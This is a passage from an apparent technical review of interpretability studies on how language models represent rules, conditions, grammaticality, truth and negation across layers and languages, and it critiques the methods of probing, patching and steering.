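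Thavarasa and Sukumar repeated the experiment in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B, and in Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Tamil and Sinhala as well as English. They translated the rule and the examples but kept the numerals and the words "dog" and "cat". Using criteria they had fixed in advance, they found a separate condition stage in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and language. The exception, Qwen3-8B in Tamil, narrowly missed one criterion at the layer their procedure selected but met the criteria at another layer.

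The condition stage also appeared with other kinds of condition in English, including whether a number belongs to the set {2, 3, 5, 7} and whether a letter is a vowel. It also appeared when the answers were "block" and "allow" or "flag" and "approve". The stage therefore isn't specific to the words "dog" and "cat" or to one comparison.

### Does the middle stage carry a verdict or a number?

Every patch in the main experiment used the same threshold of 5, so the condition was true exactly when the number was large. A hidden state that carried only "large" or "small" would have produced the same results. The test with the set 2, 3, 5 and 7 rules out size as a general explanation, but that set also stayed the same across prompts. The hidden state might therefore record only which group a number belongs to, not whether it satisfies the rule.

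A better test would use the number 6, which is greater than 5 but not greater than 7. The researchers could take the hidden state for 6 from a prompt with a threshold of 5 and patch it into a prompt with a threshold of 7. If the hidden state carried the result of applying the rule, the model would answer as if the condition were true, but if it carried only the number, the model would apply the new threshold and answer as if the condition were false. Thavarasa and Sukumar acknowledge that this test would settle the question and that they did not run it.

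These experiments offer some evidence that the model has not merely copied the number to the last token. Patching the hidden state at the number had its largest effect at layers 14 and 15, and none by layer 20. A learned direction for the condition also reproduced 67% of the full change in the gap between the two answers' logits, compared with 3% for a random direction. But a direction could reproduce that change by separating large numbers from small ones.

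The eight worked examples already show which numbers go with which answer, so a model could group the new number with similar ones without using the sentence that states the rule. Removing the examples, or making them uninformative, would show whether the condition stage depends on the stated rule.

### Would a direction for "refuse" work for "decline"?

The researchers also looked for a part of the model that chooses between two answers regardless of which words are used. At the layer where patches began to follow the answer word, they trained a small set of directions so that exchanging only the part of the hidden state along those directions would switch "dog" and "cat". This worked in every held-out test in all three models, but the same exchange switched "fox" and "owl" in at most 1.3% of cases.

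In Gemma-3-4B, the same directions worked almost perfectly when the rule was in Tamil or Chinese, so they depend on the answer words and not on the language of the rule. The answer words stayed in English, which makes this result less surprising.

For instructions such as "If the request asks for medical advice, refuse; otherwise answer", Thavarasa and Sukumar expect that an intervention on the action would stop working if "decline" replaced "refuse", while one on the condition should be more portable. They tested neither prediction directly. The condition stage appeared with several pairs of answers, but this doesn't show that a condition direction from one pair works with another.

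Their results also suggest that close synonyms might be a partial exception. They trained directions on "dog"/"cat" and "block"/"allow" together, then tested them on new pairs. The directions almost never switched "fox" and "owl". For "flag" and "approve", which resemble "block" and "allow", the success rate was 0% with one direction, 46% with two, 7% with four and 32% with eight. "Refuse" and "decline" are at least as similar, so a direction for one might work for the other, but not reliably.

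Real refusals also differ from this task because a model told to refuse doesn't usually output the word "refuse". It writes something like "I can't help with that", and might write the same thing if told to decline. A direction tied to the first words of the reply could therefore persist when the verb in the instruction changes.

### Rules that connect unrelated words

In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for layers that represent a rule but not the words that express it. Their rules were patterns of repetition, such as ABBA, which "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" both follow. Each prompt contained two complete examples of a pattern and the first three words of a third.

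The researchers trained one probe to identify which of six patterns the prompt followed. It learned from one vocabulary and they tested it on another that shared no words with it. A second probe had to identify the last word of the prompt. Both received only what each layer added to the hidden state:

Δₗ = hₗ₊₁ − hₗ

In Qwen3-8B, the pattern probe was most accurate in the middle layers, roughly where the word probe became less accurate. The study reports broadly the same result for two other Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. None of the pattern probe's training words appeared in the test, so its success is good evidence that it was not just a word detector.

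It also differs from the renamed Othello games, where the directions matched only after a rotation. This may be because "cat" and "oil" appear in the same ordinary training texts, while the two versions of Othello were entirely separate.

Part of the pattern probe's success might come from the last three words alone. If they follow ABB, for example, the pattern must be ABBA or ABBB. A probe that detected only which of these three words matched could narrow six patterns to two and be right half the time. Only accuracy above 50% requires information from the complete examples. Zhang and colleagues plot their accuracies as curves without giving the values.

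The fall in the word probe's accuracy is harder to interpret. A layer can add little information about a word while the word remains readable in the full hidden state, where earlier layers put it. The two probes also had different numbers of classes, and the researchers compressed the word probe's input to at most 200 dimensions. Comparing the word probe's accuracy between layers is reasonable, but a lower score than the pattern probe's doesn't mean that a layer contains less information about the word than about the pattern.

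Zhang and colleagues also tested which attention heads matter for solving arithmetic word problems. Accuracy fell more when they ablated heads that, by their measure, combine information from several sources than when they ablated random heads. This result suggests that such heads are important for reasoning, but the experiment didn't test whether the model uses the directions the pattern probe found.

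### Grammatical errors and the features that respond to them

Grammar also has rules with clear violations. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (Hardy and Padó, 2026) used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, only one of which is grammatical. The pairs cover 13 phenomena, such as subject-verb agreement.

The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features that were more active on the ungrammatical sentences, then set these features to zero. If the features detect errors and make the model assign such sentences a low probability, removing them should make the ungrammatical sentences more probable without changing the probability of the grammatical ones. The researchers tested this prediction with three criteria and compared each result with the effect of removing random features. The table gives the number of phenomena, out of 13, that passed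 each criterion and its statistical test in at least one layer.

| Criterion | GPT-2 | Gemma-3 270M | Gemma-3 1B | Gemma-3 4B | Qwen3.5 2B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrammatical sentences become more probable | 9 | 13 | 13 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Grammatical sentences hardly change | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Ungrammatical sentences benefit more | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| All three in the same layer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

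Removing the features usually made ungrammatical sentences more probable, but it usually changed the probability of grammatical ones too. Only one phenomenon in GPT-2, the oldest and smallest of the models, met all three criteria. Hardy and Padó conclude that the features often carry information about how fluent a sentence is in general. Measuring only the effect on ungrammatical sentences would have turned up apparent error detectors in every model.

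The third criterion, however, doesn't quite measure what its name suggests. The researchers calculated it from the sentences' log-likelihoods after ablation:

L′(bad) − L′(good) = [L(bad) − L(good)] + [change in bad − change in good]

Only the second bracket measures whether the ablation helped ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones. The first is the difference that existed before the ablation, and it can be much larger. The per-phenomenon results for GPT-2 show how this affects the conclusion.

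| Phenomenon | Change, ungrammatical | Change, grammatical | Difference | Third criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers | +0.44 | +0.13 | 0.31 | Met |
| Agreement of determiner and noun | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 | Not met |
| Agreement of subject and verb | +0.26 | +0.23 | 0.03 | Not met |
| Which arguments a verb can take | −0.02 | −0.03 | 0.01 | Met |

Determiners failed the criterion with a difference of 0.14, while verb arguments passed with 0.01. The difference was positive in 12 of the 13 phenomena. Some of the features may therefore be partly selective, but these figures come from the layer that met the most criteria for each phenomenon, which favours positive results.

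This correction doesn't affect the second criterion, which most phenomena also failed. The features do more than detect errors. But the model may still have a selective signal. Hardy and Padó note that the relevant information could be spread across several layers or merged into other features.

### From exact rules to social and legal ones

Results from Othello and grammar transfer poorly to social rules because the training data differ in how often rules are broken. OthelloGPT was trained only on legal moves, and ungrammatical sentences are uncommon in edited text. In both cases, a signal for unexpected input could look like a signal for broken rules. But novels and newspapers are full of theft, lying and bad manners. A report that someone jumped a queue needn't be more surprising than a report that he waited, so a model would need some other way to distinguish the two, such as information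 about how people react to each.

Many social and legal rules are also inexact. A program can't calculate from the positions of the cars whether a driver took "reasonable care". The experiments in this section show that models can carry information about exact rules without any of the usual vocabulary, but they don't show that models treat vague standards the same way.

The artificial instructions most resemble legal rules that set a limit. "If the order total exceeds the limit, flag it; otherwise approve" has the same form as the rule about dogs and cats. Yet most detectors performed close to chance on Sadhu and colleagues' crossed cases, which also depended on comparing two numbers. The artificial task is easier because it doesn't require choosing between limits and it supplies eight examples.

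Researchers could add these complications one at a time. They could first remove the examples and vary the threshold, then add a second type of account, and finally use the full legal text. Patching at each step would show whether the condition stage disappears when the model has to choose between limits, or whether it remains and the detectors fail to detect it.

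## At which layers does the separation appear?

When Gemma-3-4B followed a conditional rule, the last token's hidden state carried the condition at layer 22 and the answer word at layer 23. A researcher who examined only layer 23 would have missed the condition. Many studies therefore examine every layer. Depth might also help distinguish a rule from its words, because the words enter the model at the start, but the model has to compute whether a rule applies.

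### How a layer profile is made

A layer profile is a curve that shows how a score changes with depth. To make one, a researcher records the hidden state of the same token after every layer, fits a separate direction at each layer, and scores each direction on held-out texts. The profile can also include layer 0, the token's vector before any layer has processed it. To compare models of different sizes, the researcher divides each layer's number by the model's total number of layers, so layer 16 of 32 and layer 14 of 28 both have a relative depth of 0.5. Some studies number the first layer 0 and others 1, so a difference of about 0.03 between studies is not meaningful.

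She can plot at least four scores, and they need not peak at the same layer.

| Curve | What it measures | Why its peak can differ from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Decodability | How well a probe predicts the label on texts like its training texts | It may reach its ceiling early and stay there |
| Class separation | How far apart the classes lie, compared with the spread within each | It can keep rising after decodability has reached its ceiling |
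| Transfer | How well the probe predicts the label on a new kind of text | It falls where the direction depends on peculiarities of the training texts |
| Effect of an intervention | How much the answer changes when she alters the hidden state | It depends on what the remaining layers do with the change |

Shi's Fisher ratio J measures class separation as the squared distance between the two classes' average scores, divided by the sum of their variances. If the averages are 4 apart and each variance is 1, J is 8, and with normally distributed scores the AUROC is 0.998. If the gap grows to 6 at the next layer and the variances stay the same, J rises to 18, but the AUROC can rise by only about 0.002.

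For classes of equal size, J also determines the correlation r between the score and the label:

r² = J / (J + 2)

Two of Shi's results are hard to reconcile. In Qwen2.5-7B, J was below 1 by layer 15, which corresponds to a correlation below 0.58. In Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was above 0.85 at almost every layer, which corresponds to a J above 5.2. The separation may really vary sharply across layers in Qwen and stay nearly constant in the other two models. But Shi computed J on validation examples and, at least for Qwen, computed the correlation on training examples. A probe with about 4,000 weights can fit almost any labelling of 720 training examples, so the training correlation could be high at every layer even if the probe did not generalize.

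An intervention that replaces the last token's whole hidden state after the final layer changes everything the model computes its prediction from. The effect is therefore always complete at that layer, so the layer where it peaks doesn't show where the separation appears. Liga and colleagues instead recorded the first layer at which the replacement recovered half of the difference between the two versions of a pair.

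Steering at neighbouring layers doesn't provide independent evidence. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so a vector added at layer 6 is still present at layer 10 unless the layers in between cancel it. Shi steered at each of layers 6 to 15 with the direction from layer 10 and found an effect every time. These results show that the effect doesn't depend on one exact layer, but they are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

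### Words and languages by depth

Knowing where models hold information about words helps us judge whether depth can separate rules from words. Li and Subramani examined this in 25 models and six languages, using the hidden state at each word. A linear classifier identified the word's base form with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in the first layers, but accuracy fell with depth. In Turkish it fell from 0.95 to 0.25, while in Russian it was still between 0.6 and 0.8 in the final layers.

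By contrast, accuracy for inflection, such as tense and number, stayed between about 0.9 and 1.0 at every layer in most languages. If a data set states its rules in the present tense ("Visitors sign the book") and its other texts in the past ("Visitors signed the book"), a probe that detects only tense could therefore tell the two apart at any layer.

Probes can also identify the language of a text at almost every layer. Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, trained probes to tell English, Spanish, French, German and Chinese apart in six models. Accuracy was about 20% at layer 0, as expected from guessing, and rose by an average of 76 percentage points at layer 1. It mostly stayed high after that, but for Chinese in GPT-OSS-20B it fell from 97% at layer 1 to 59% at the last layer.

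The low score at layer 0 probably reflects the method more than the models. Kim and Lee used the final token, which at layer 0 contains no information about the rest of the sentence. If most sentences end in a full stop, the probe has almost no information for identifying the language. One round of attention then adds information from the other words, which makes the language easy to identify.

### Early and flat profiles

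If a linear probe can decode a label after the first layer, that suggests the probe is using surface cues. By then, the last token has received only one weighted mixture of information from the earlier tokens, followed by one small network. A linear probe on this hidden state can't do much more than a weighted count of words. That is enough to detect "must", but probably not to find a limit of 90 days and a period of 400 days and compare them.

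A score that is equally high at every layer raises the same suspicion. If 30 further layers of computation don't improve the score, the label probably doesn't require them. So if Shi's flat correlations in Mistral and Llama hold on new texts, they would be consistent with a detector of template words.

A probe that scores perfectly at layer 1 can't improve at later layers, so a flat line at 1.00 may only mean that the test is too easy. The label may also be simple enough to read from a few words, such as whether a question mentions a rule. It helps to add a horizontal line to any plot of probe scores by layer, showing the score of a word-count classifier. Layers where the probe doesn't score above that line provide no evidence of anything beyond the words.

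### Should a concept appear only in the middle?

Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI, proposed a stricter check in an early study of directions. A complex concept should be found only in the middle layers. If an intervention also works at the first or last layer, it is probably just swapping one token for another.

Fabien's main example was gender in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers. The simplest candidate for a gender direction was the difference between the output vectors for "she" and "he". Intervening along it worked on simple tests at the last layer, where the model is about to produce one of those words, but failed in the middle layers. But a direction that Fabien found in the middle layers by training on English sentences also worked on French ones, which it could not have done by exchanging English pronouns.

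But the check doesn't exclude word meaning, which is also available in the middle layers. Li and Subramani found that accuracy for base forms declined gradually instead of vanishing after the first layers. In a study described in an earlier section, the middle layers produced the most failures due to wording, although the input words were harder to decode there. A direction for the vocabulary of obligation could respond to "must", "required" and the French "doit" alike, peak in the middle layers, and still respond to "It must have rained", which expresses no obligation. Fabien's results have a similar limit, since "elle" means much the same as "she".

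Requiring the separation to appear only in the middle layers can also reject a real signal, because a model about to answer "forbidden" must have that verdict present at the last layer. The requirement is therefore too strict for testing whether the separation can be decoded. It makes more sense for interventions, because a direction that works only at the last layer may just promote an output word. Fabien later became less confident in the method used to find the directions, partly because removing the gender direction did not consistently reduce gender bias on benchmarks.

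### Truth directions change with depth

Depth gives clearer evidence when transfer is measured at every layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, using statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. From layer 8 on, the probes classified new statements of the same kind almost perfectly. The researchers then tested the probes on negated statements such as "The city of Boston is not in Australia".

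At layers 4 to 10, probes trained only on affirmative statements had an AUROC close to 0 on negated statements, so they ranked nearly all the false negated statements above the true ones. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on both affirmative and negated statements. Decodability was already near-perfect at layer 8, although the probe there was detecting something other than truth.

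Poulis and colleagues compared two directions to see what had changed. One separates true from false statements whether or not they contain a negation. The other separates true from false affirmative statements but reverses the two for negated statements. The table gives the share of truth-related variance that each direction explained.

| Layer | Direction that ignores negation | Direction that negation reverses |
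|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

By layer 16, the direction that ignores negation explained more than the other one. Layer 12 was a point of transition, so a researcher who looked only there might wrongly conclude that the model represents truth with two equally important directions.

Poulis and colleagues say that the early probes mainly capture sentence polarity, meaning whether a statement is affirmative or negated. That can't be the whole explanation, because all the training statements were affirmative, so polarity could not have separated them. The early probes more likely detect whether the city and the country belong together. Paris and France do, which makes "Paris is in France" true but "Paris is not in France" false, so a probe that detects the match would produce the reversal on negated statements.

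A compliance probe trained on an early layer could make a similar mistake. Under a smoking ban, it might detect only that the text mentions smoking, and so flag both "He smoked in the ward" and "He did not smoke in the ward". Testing such pairs at every layer would show whether the mistake disappears in later layers.

The depth also depended on the task. Simple arithmetic, such as "37 + 15 = 52", became separable in much later layers than simple facts. Statements about how many of five cities are in a given country also became separable late, with an AUROC of only about 0.75 at best. Adding the question "Is the following correct?" shifted the arithmetic signal even later, and it peaked only in the last layers.

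If rules behave similarly, a breach of a flat ban should be decodable at an earlier layer than a breach of a numerical limit. A study that examined both at one early layer could wrongly conclude that the model represents only the ban. This delay might also contribute to the poor results on Sadhu and colleagues' crossed cases, which depend on comparing two numbers. However, step-by-step reasoning helped much more than training new probes did.

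### The difficulty of problems in 21 languages

A profile can also have two peaks that are far apart. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to translate about 4,000 problems from American mathematics competitions into 20 other languages. Each problem had a difficulty score based on how often people solved it. The study trained linear probes to predict this score from the last token's hidden state in one language, then tested them on unseen problems in the same language and in the others.

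In Llama-3.1-8B, the best layer for probes averaged 30.05 of 32 when they were tested in the language they were trained on, and 15.67 when they were tested in other languages. The next table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty for each choice of layer, calculated from the averages and drops that Civelli and colleagues report.

| Choice of layer | Tested in the same language | Tested in another language |
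|---|---|---|
| Best for the same language (about 30) | 0.822 | 0.606 |
| Best for other languages (about 16) | 0.808 | 0.783 |

Moving from layer 30 to layer 16 barely lowers the score in the same language and raises it by 0.177 in other languages. Because the same-language curve is nearly flat, its peak at layer 30 is a poor guide to where the model represents difficulty, and the transfer curve is much more informative.

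Civelli and colleagues conclude that the model first forms an estimate of difficulty that does not depend on language, then makes it specific to the language. The drop in transfer supports the second step. The first is less certain, because a probe could also transfer by relying on features that translation preserves, such as formulas, numerals and, roughly, a problem's length. Translated regulations raise the same problem, because they keep their dates, amounts and numbered clauses.

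### Depths found so far

The table lists the depths that studies of rules and related topics have reported, where 0 is the start of the model and 1 is the end.

| What the study located | Measure | Model | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule or consequence framing (Shi) | Highest Fisher ratio | Llama-3.1-8B; Qwen2.5-7B; Mistral-7B | 0.34; 0.36; 0.47 |
| Moral verdict, without "morally" (Liga and colleagues) | First layer where replacing the hidden state recovers half the effect | 14 models | 0.53 |
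| Moral verdict, with "morally" (Liga and colleagues) | Same | 14 models | 0.67 |
| Moral or other norm (Liga and colleagues) | Highest AUROC of the Jacobian lens | 8 models up to 3B | 0.6–0.9 |
| Condition of a rule (Thavarasa and Sukumar) | Layer where patches most reliably follow the condition | Gemma-3-12B; Gemma-3-4B; Qwen3-8B | 0.56; 0.62–0.65; 0.64 |
| Answer word of a rule (Thavarasa and Sukumar) | First layer where patches follow the answer word | Gemma-3-12B; Gemma-3-4B; Qwen3-8B | 0.60–0.73; 0.68; 0.83 |
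| Difficulty, same language (Civelli and colleagues) | Highest rank correlation | Llama-3.1-8B; Qwen3-8B | 0.94; 0.40 |
| Difficulty, other languages (Civelli and colleagues) | Highest rank correlation | Llama-3.1-8B; Qwen3-8B | 0.49; 0.24 |

The table doesn't establish that a model first processes the framing, then forms a verdict and then selects a word, because the layers were measured in different ways. Shi's figure is the layer where two classes lie furthest apart, while the figure for moral verdicts is the layer where an effect reaches half its full size. The prompts and most of the models also differ.

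Comparisons are safe only between rows that share a study, a measure and a set of models. The two rows for moral verdicts meet this standard, and the verdict forms later when "morally" is present. The content of the phrase made little difference, since without that word moral and other norms had the same depth in 11 of the 14 models. The two rows for difficulty can also be compared within each model. So can the rows for the condition and the answer word, although one records a peak and the other a starting point.

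The difficulty rows also show that the depth of the peak can vary widely between models. With the same problems and the same measure, the same-language peak was at 0.94 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.40 in Qwen3-8B. A depth found in one model may therefore be a poor guide to the depth in another. Shi's three peaks lie closer together, between 0.34 and 0.47, but they come from only three models. Three peaks placed at random would fall that close together about 4% of the time, or 16% if all of them had to be in the middle half of the model.

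### Choosing the layer on the test data

Choosing the best layer by its score on the test texts inflates that score, and the effect can be large when the test is small. A probe that only guessed on Shi's 32 newly written questions would average 50% at any single layer, but its best score across 28 layers would be about 68% if the layers erred independently. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real inflation would be smaller, but a guessing probe could still appear to work. Shi avoided this by using separate validation examples to choose layer 10.

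Civelli and colleagues used the test problems both to find the peak scores and to choose the strength of regularisation. With about 1,000 test problems, this should inflate the scores only slightly, but the location of a peak is less reliable. Layers 30 and 16 differ by only 0.014 in the same language, and a correlation of this size has a sampling error of about 0.01. The peak recurred in all the languages, but they share the same test problems, so a chance advantage could recur across them. The loss of 0.177 in transfer is far too large to be due to chance.

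Even a procedure fixed in advance doesn't choose a layer reliably when the curve is flat. Thavarasa and Sukumar decided beforehand to use the layer where patching changed the answer most often. In Qwen3-8B, this rate was at least 0.95 from layer 23 until the answer word dominated, so single prompts determined which layer ranked first. The chosen layer varied between 23 and 27 across the six languages, although the condition was clearest at layer 23 in all of them. This explains the near miss in Tamil, where the procedure selected layer 25. Reporting every layer within a small margin of the best would have avoided this.

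The usual remedy is to use one set of texts to fit the direction, a second to choose the layer, and a third to test the result. But if the second set resembles the training texts, the chosen layer may be one where the probe depends on peculiarities of those texts. In Llama-3.1-8B, choosing by same-language performance would lead to a layer near 30, where transfer is poor. A researcher who wants a direction for rules that works on new wording should choose the layer on one kind of new wording and test it on another, for example by training on commands, choosing the layer on public notices, and testing on stories.

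## Does a direction found in one language work in another?

A probe trained on English sentences containing "must" can't rely on that token in Chinese texts, which don't contain it. If the probe still separates rules from other texts, it has detected something other than the English word. But translation preserves what the words mean, so the direction may track that meaning rather than whether a text states a rule.

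### What a change of language excludes

Researchers have long trained classifiers in one language and tested them in another. *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (2019) did this with an early multilingual model and found that transfer worked surprisingly well, especially between languages with similar structures. Transfer doesn't require a shared vocabulary. *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations* (2019) adapted a model trained on one language to others by changing only its word-level component, and this model did about as well as models trained on several languages together.

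A multilingual model may give "must" and its Chinese counterpart "bìxū" similar hidden states, so a probe could transfer perfectly from English to Chinese while still relying on the word instead of the rule. In the earlier worked example, hidden states had the form (r, 3k), where r stood for the rule and k for the word "must", and the probe used the direction (1, 2.4) with a threshold of 4.1. If "bìxū" also adds 3 to the second entry and accompanies rules as often as "must" does, the probe will be right 90% of the time in Chinese, as it was in English, and wrong on every text where the word and the rule disagree.

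Suppose instead that "bìxū" adds nothing to that entry. Chinese rules will score 1 and other texts 0, so the AUROC will be 1. But every score will fall below 4.1, so the probe will classify every text as "not a rule". A researcher who measured only accuracy would wrongly conclude that the direction had failed.

A similar problem occurs within English. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* tested its moral probes on narrative dilemmas, and their thresholds no longer worked, but the directions still scored the moral text above the matched neutral text in more than 90% of pairs. Comparisons between languages should therefore use the ranking of scores or set a new threshold for each language.

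### What else survives translation

Word meaning is not the only confound that can cross from one language to another.

| What carries over | Example | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| A copied template | Every rule question has the same translated opening | Write new questions in each language |
| Shared spelling and numerals | "Obligatory" resembles the French "obligatoire", and "90" stays the same | Test a text-only classifier across the languages |
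| Translation style | A translator makes regulations stiff but leaves remarks natural | Use texts by native writers |
| Obligation without a separate verb | Turkish adds "-meli" or "-malı" to the verb | Code the grammar as well as the words |
| A changed label | Readers in one place take a notice as a rule, others as advice | Ask native readers whether the text states a rule |

For the second row, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes a "transfer floor", which is the accuracy of a classifier trained on short sequences of words or characters in the source texts and tested unchanged on the target texts. The floor can be far from 50%. A classifier trained on the wording of "larger than" statements was wrong about every "smaller than" statement, presumably because the same pairs of numbers had the opposite truth value. Between English and Chinese, the floor would show whether the label can be predicted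 from numerals, names or punctuation.

Translation can also unbalance a carefully balanced dataset. English uses "must" both for duties and for confident guesses such as "It must have rained." Chinese usually expresses such a guess with "yīdìng" rather than "bìxū", the word for obligation. So even if "must" is equally common in the English rules and non-rules, "bìxū" might appear mainly in the rules after translation. Japanese creates a different problem, because a common way to say "must go" literally means "if one doesn't go, it won't do". A probe that responds to negation could mistake this obligation for a prohibition.

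The labels may also change between languages. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that models' moral judgments differ across six languages, using translated benchmarks and a collection gathered separately in each language. If a model supplies the labels in a new language, a direction could fail to transfer because of those differences.

### A detector of "not" that works in every language

A direction for negation can transfer well between languages and still depend on the words that mark negation. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, studied six models with 1 to 12 billion parameters in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. They computed the direction by subtracting the average hidden state of 150 affirmative sentences from the average for their negated versions. While the model translated a sentence, they added the direction to make the translation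 negative or subtracted it to make the translation affirmative. They counted an attempt as a success only if the translation also kept the rest of the content.

The English direction added negation 48–100% of the time and removed it 77–99% of the time, depending on the model and source language. Across all language pairs, each model's success rates averaged about 80% to 95%, while random directions usually had no success. Cosine similarities between directions from different languages ranged from 0.48 to 0.82. In the three models tested further, the English direction also worked at least 85% of the time in Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian.

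Nguyen and colleagues then used English sentences to select one sparse autoencoder feature in each of three models. The Gemma-3-4B feature responds strongly to negation markers, including the English "not" and the Vietnamese "không", while the Llama-3.1-8B feature responds to other words in negated sentences. Across the four languages, steering succeeded 91–97% of the time with the Gemma feature and 57–92% with the Llama feature.

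The models differ, so this doesn't show that marker detectors transfer better in general. But a feature that detects markers can transfer almost perfectly. A feature that responds to "must", "doit" and "bìxū" could do the same without detecting whether a text states a rule.

In 44 cases, a model translated a negated Chinese sentence into English with a prefix or an antonym, such as "unwilling" for "bù yuànyì" ("not willing"). Subtracting the negation direction reversed the meaning in 68% of these cases. Since these translations had no "not" to delete, the effect seems at first to go beyond the markers.

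However, the marker "bù" was still in the Chinese source, and the intervention may have cancelled its effect. A harder test would use source sentences with words such as "fail" or "lack", which are negative without a separate marker. The equivalent test for rules would use notices such as "Shoes off inside".

### Grammaticality has no keywords

Transfer is stronger evidence when no particular word goes with the label. Rules often contain "must", but ungrammatical sentences have no such word in common. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) damaged 50,000 English sentences by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained a linear probe to separate the originals from the damaged versions, then tested it on existing collections of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in six other languages. The table gives the AUROC of the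 probe and of the probability the model assigned to each sentence.

| Language | Probe, Gemma-2-9B | Probability, Gemma-2-9B | Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | Probability, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Dutch | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Italian | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Russian | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Japanese | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Chinese | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

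The probe did better in every row, so it detected more than the probability the model assigned to each sentence. Still, most of the scores are modest, and the probe's advantage for Llama in Chinese was only 0.03. When the two versions of a Dutch sentence were compared directly, sentence probability picked the grammatical one slightly more often than the probe did. Wang and colleagues also report that probes trained on other languages transferred less well than the English one. They suggest this is because English dominates the training data.

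Each language has its own collection, and the kinds of error differ between them. A lower score in Chinese than in Swedish could mean that the direction transfers less well to Chinese, or that the Chinese errors are harder to detect. A probe trained on Chinese would help distinguish these explanations.

In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) first checked whether probes could be trained successfully within other languages. They trained difference-of-means probes on five models in German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin, and counted a probe as successful if it beat probes trained on shuffled labels by at least five percentage points. The successful probes had an average accuracy of 61.4%, not far below the 66.6% for English. The models therefore carried a signal in these languages that an English probe might detect.

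Transfer from English depended heavily on the model. The share of successful probes fell slightly in the two Llama models but sharply in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. Li and Kim link the Llama result to explicitly multilingual training, but Qwen3 is also multilingual, so this can't be the whole explanation. They read the hidden states only after the last layer. A middle layer might have shown more transfer, since the probes for problem difficulty in the previous section transferred best near the middle of the model.

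Li and Kim's English experiments include a control that could be adapted to rules. Grammatical sentences tend to be more probable than ungrammatical ones, so they reversed this in the training data by choosing improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Accuracy fell by at most 3.19 percentage points in any of 25 models. The equivalent for rules would be to train a probe on rules without "must" and other texts with it. If the probe still recognised ordinary rules, in English or in Chinese, it could not be relying on obligation words.

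### The probe has to work in its own language first

Poor transfer means little if the probe never worked in the language it was trained on. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, shows how this can distort a comparison of many languages. He trained probes in XGLM-1.7B, a multilingual model, to detect subject-verb agreement errors in 17 languages. He trained each probe on at most 180 sentence pairs and tested it on the other 16 languages.

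Transfer was worse between languages with more different syntax, with a correlation of −0.66 between accuracy and distance. This may not mean that related languages share a direction, because in four of the five languages most distant from the rest, the probe did no better than guessing even on new sentences in the same language. Its accuracy was 0.375 in Hindi, 0.433 in Urdu, 0.493 in Turkish and 0.497 in Arabic.

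Without the languages whose probes failed, the correlation weakened to −0.47, and the share of variance that distance explained fell from 43% to 22%. Those languages were distant ones, so removing them also narrowed the range of distances, which can weaken a correlation on its own. The data can't separate the effect of distance from the effect of unreliable probes, so Rahbar doesn't claim that failed probes caused half of the original pattern.

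He also added each language's direction to the model's hidden states while it processed another language. This strengthened the model's preference for the grammatical sentence by 2.85 nats more than random directions did. (A nat is a unit of log-probability, and a change of 2.85 nats multiplies the odds by about 17.) Each language's own direction had a larger effect, 6.21 nats.

Steering had a positive average effect on other languages for every source language, including the four whose probes had failed. So a direction can influence a model even when it classifies poorly. Unlike probe accuracy, the effect of steering showed no reliable decline with distance between languages.

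The decline was not statistically significant once the test accounted for the overlap between language pairs. Seventeen languages make 272 ordered pairs, but each language appears in 32 of them, so the pairs aren't independent. Treating them as independent gave a p-value of 0.0006. When Rahbar permuted the languages instead of the pairs, the p-value was 0.155. A study of rules in four languages would have the same problem, with 12 ordered pairs but only four independent languages.

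### Steering towards valid conclusions

Logical validity is a closer parallel to rule status, because an argument's validity doesn't depend on how plausible it sounds. In *Can Activation Steering Generalize Across Languages?*, Maraia, Ranaldi and colleagues (2026) used syllogisms, which are arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises. To separate validity from plausibility, they labelled each syllogism for both and averaged accuracy over the four combinations. They translated the syllogisms from English into nine languages with GPT-4, translated them back to check the meaning, and had bilingual reviewers examine the results.

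Their method first uses an English-trained probe to guess whether the argument is valid. It then moves the hidden state h towards C, the average hidden state of English arguments in the chosen class:

h′ = h + α(C − h)

The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after this intervention.

| Model | English, before | English, after | Other languages, before | Other languages, after |
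|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78 | 97 | 65 | 83 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 73 | 90 | 67 | 82 |
| Mistral-7B | 64 | 92 | 60 | 72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59 | 87 | 58 | 77 |

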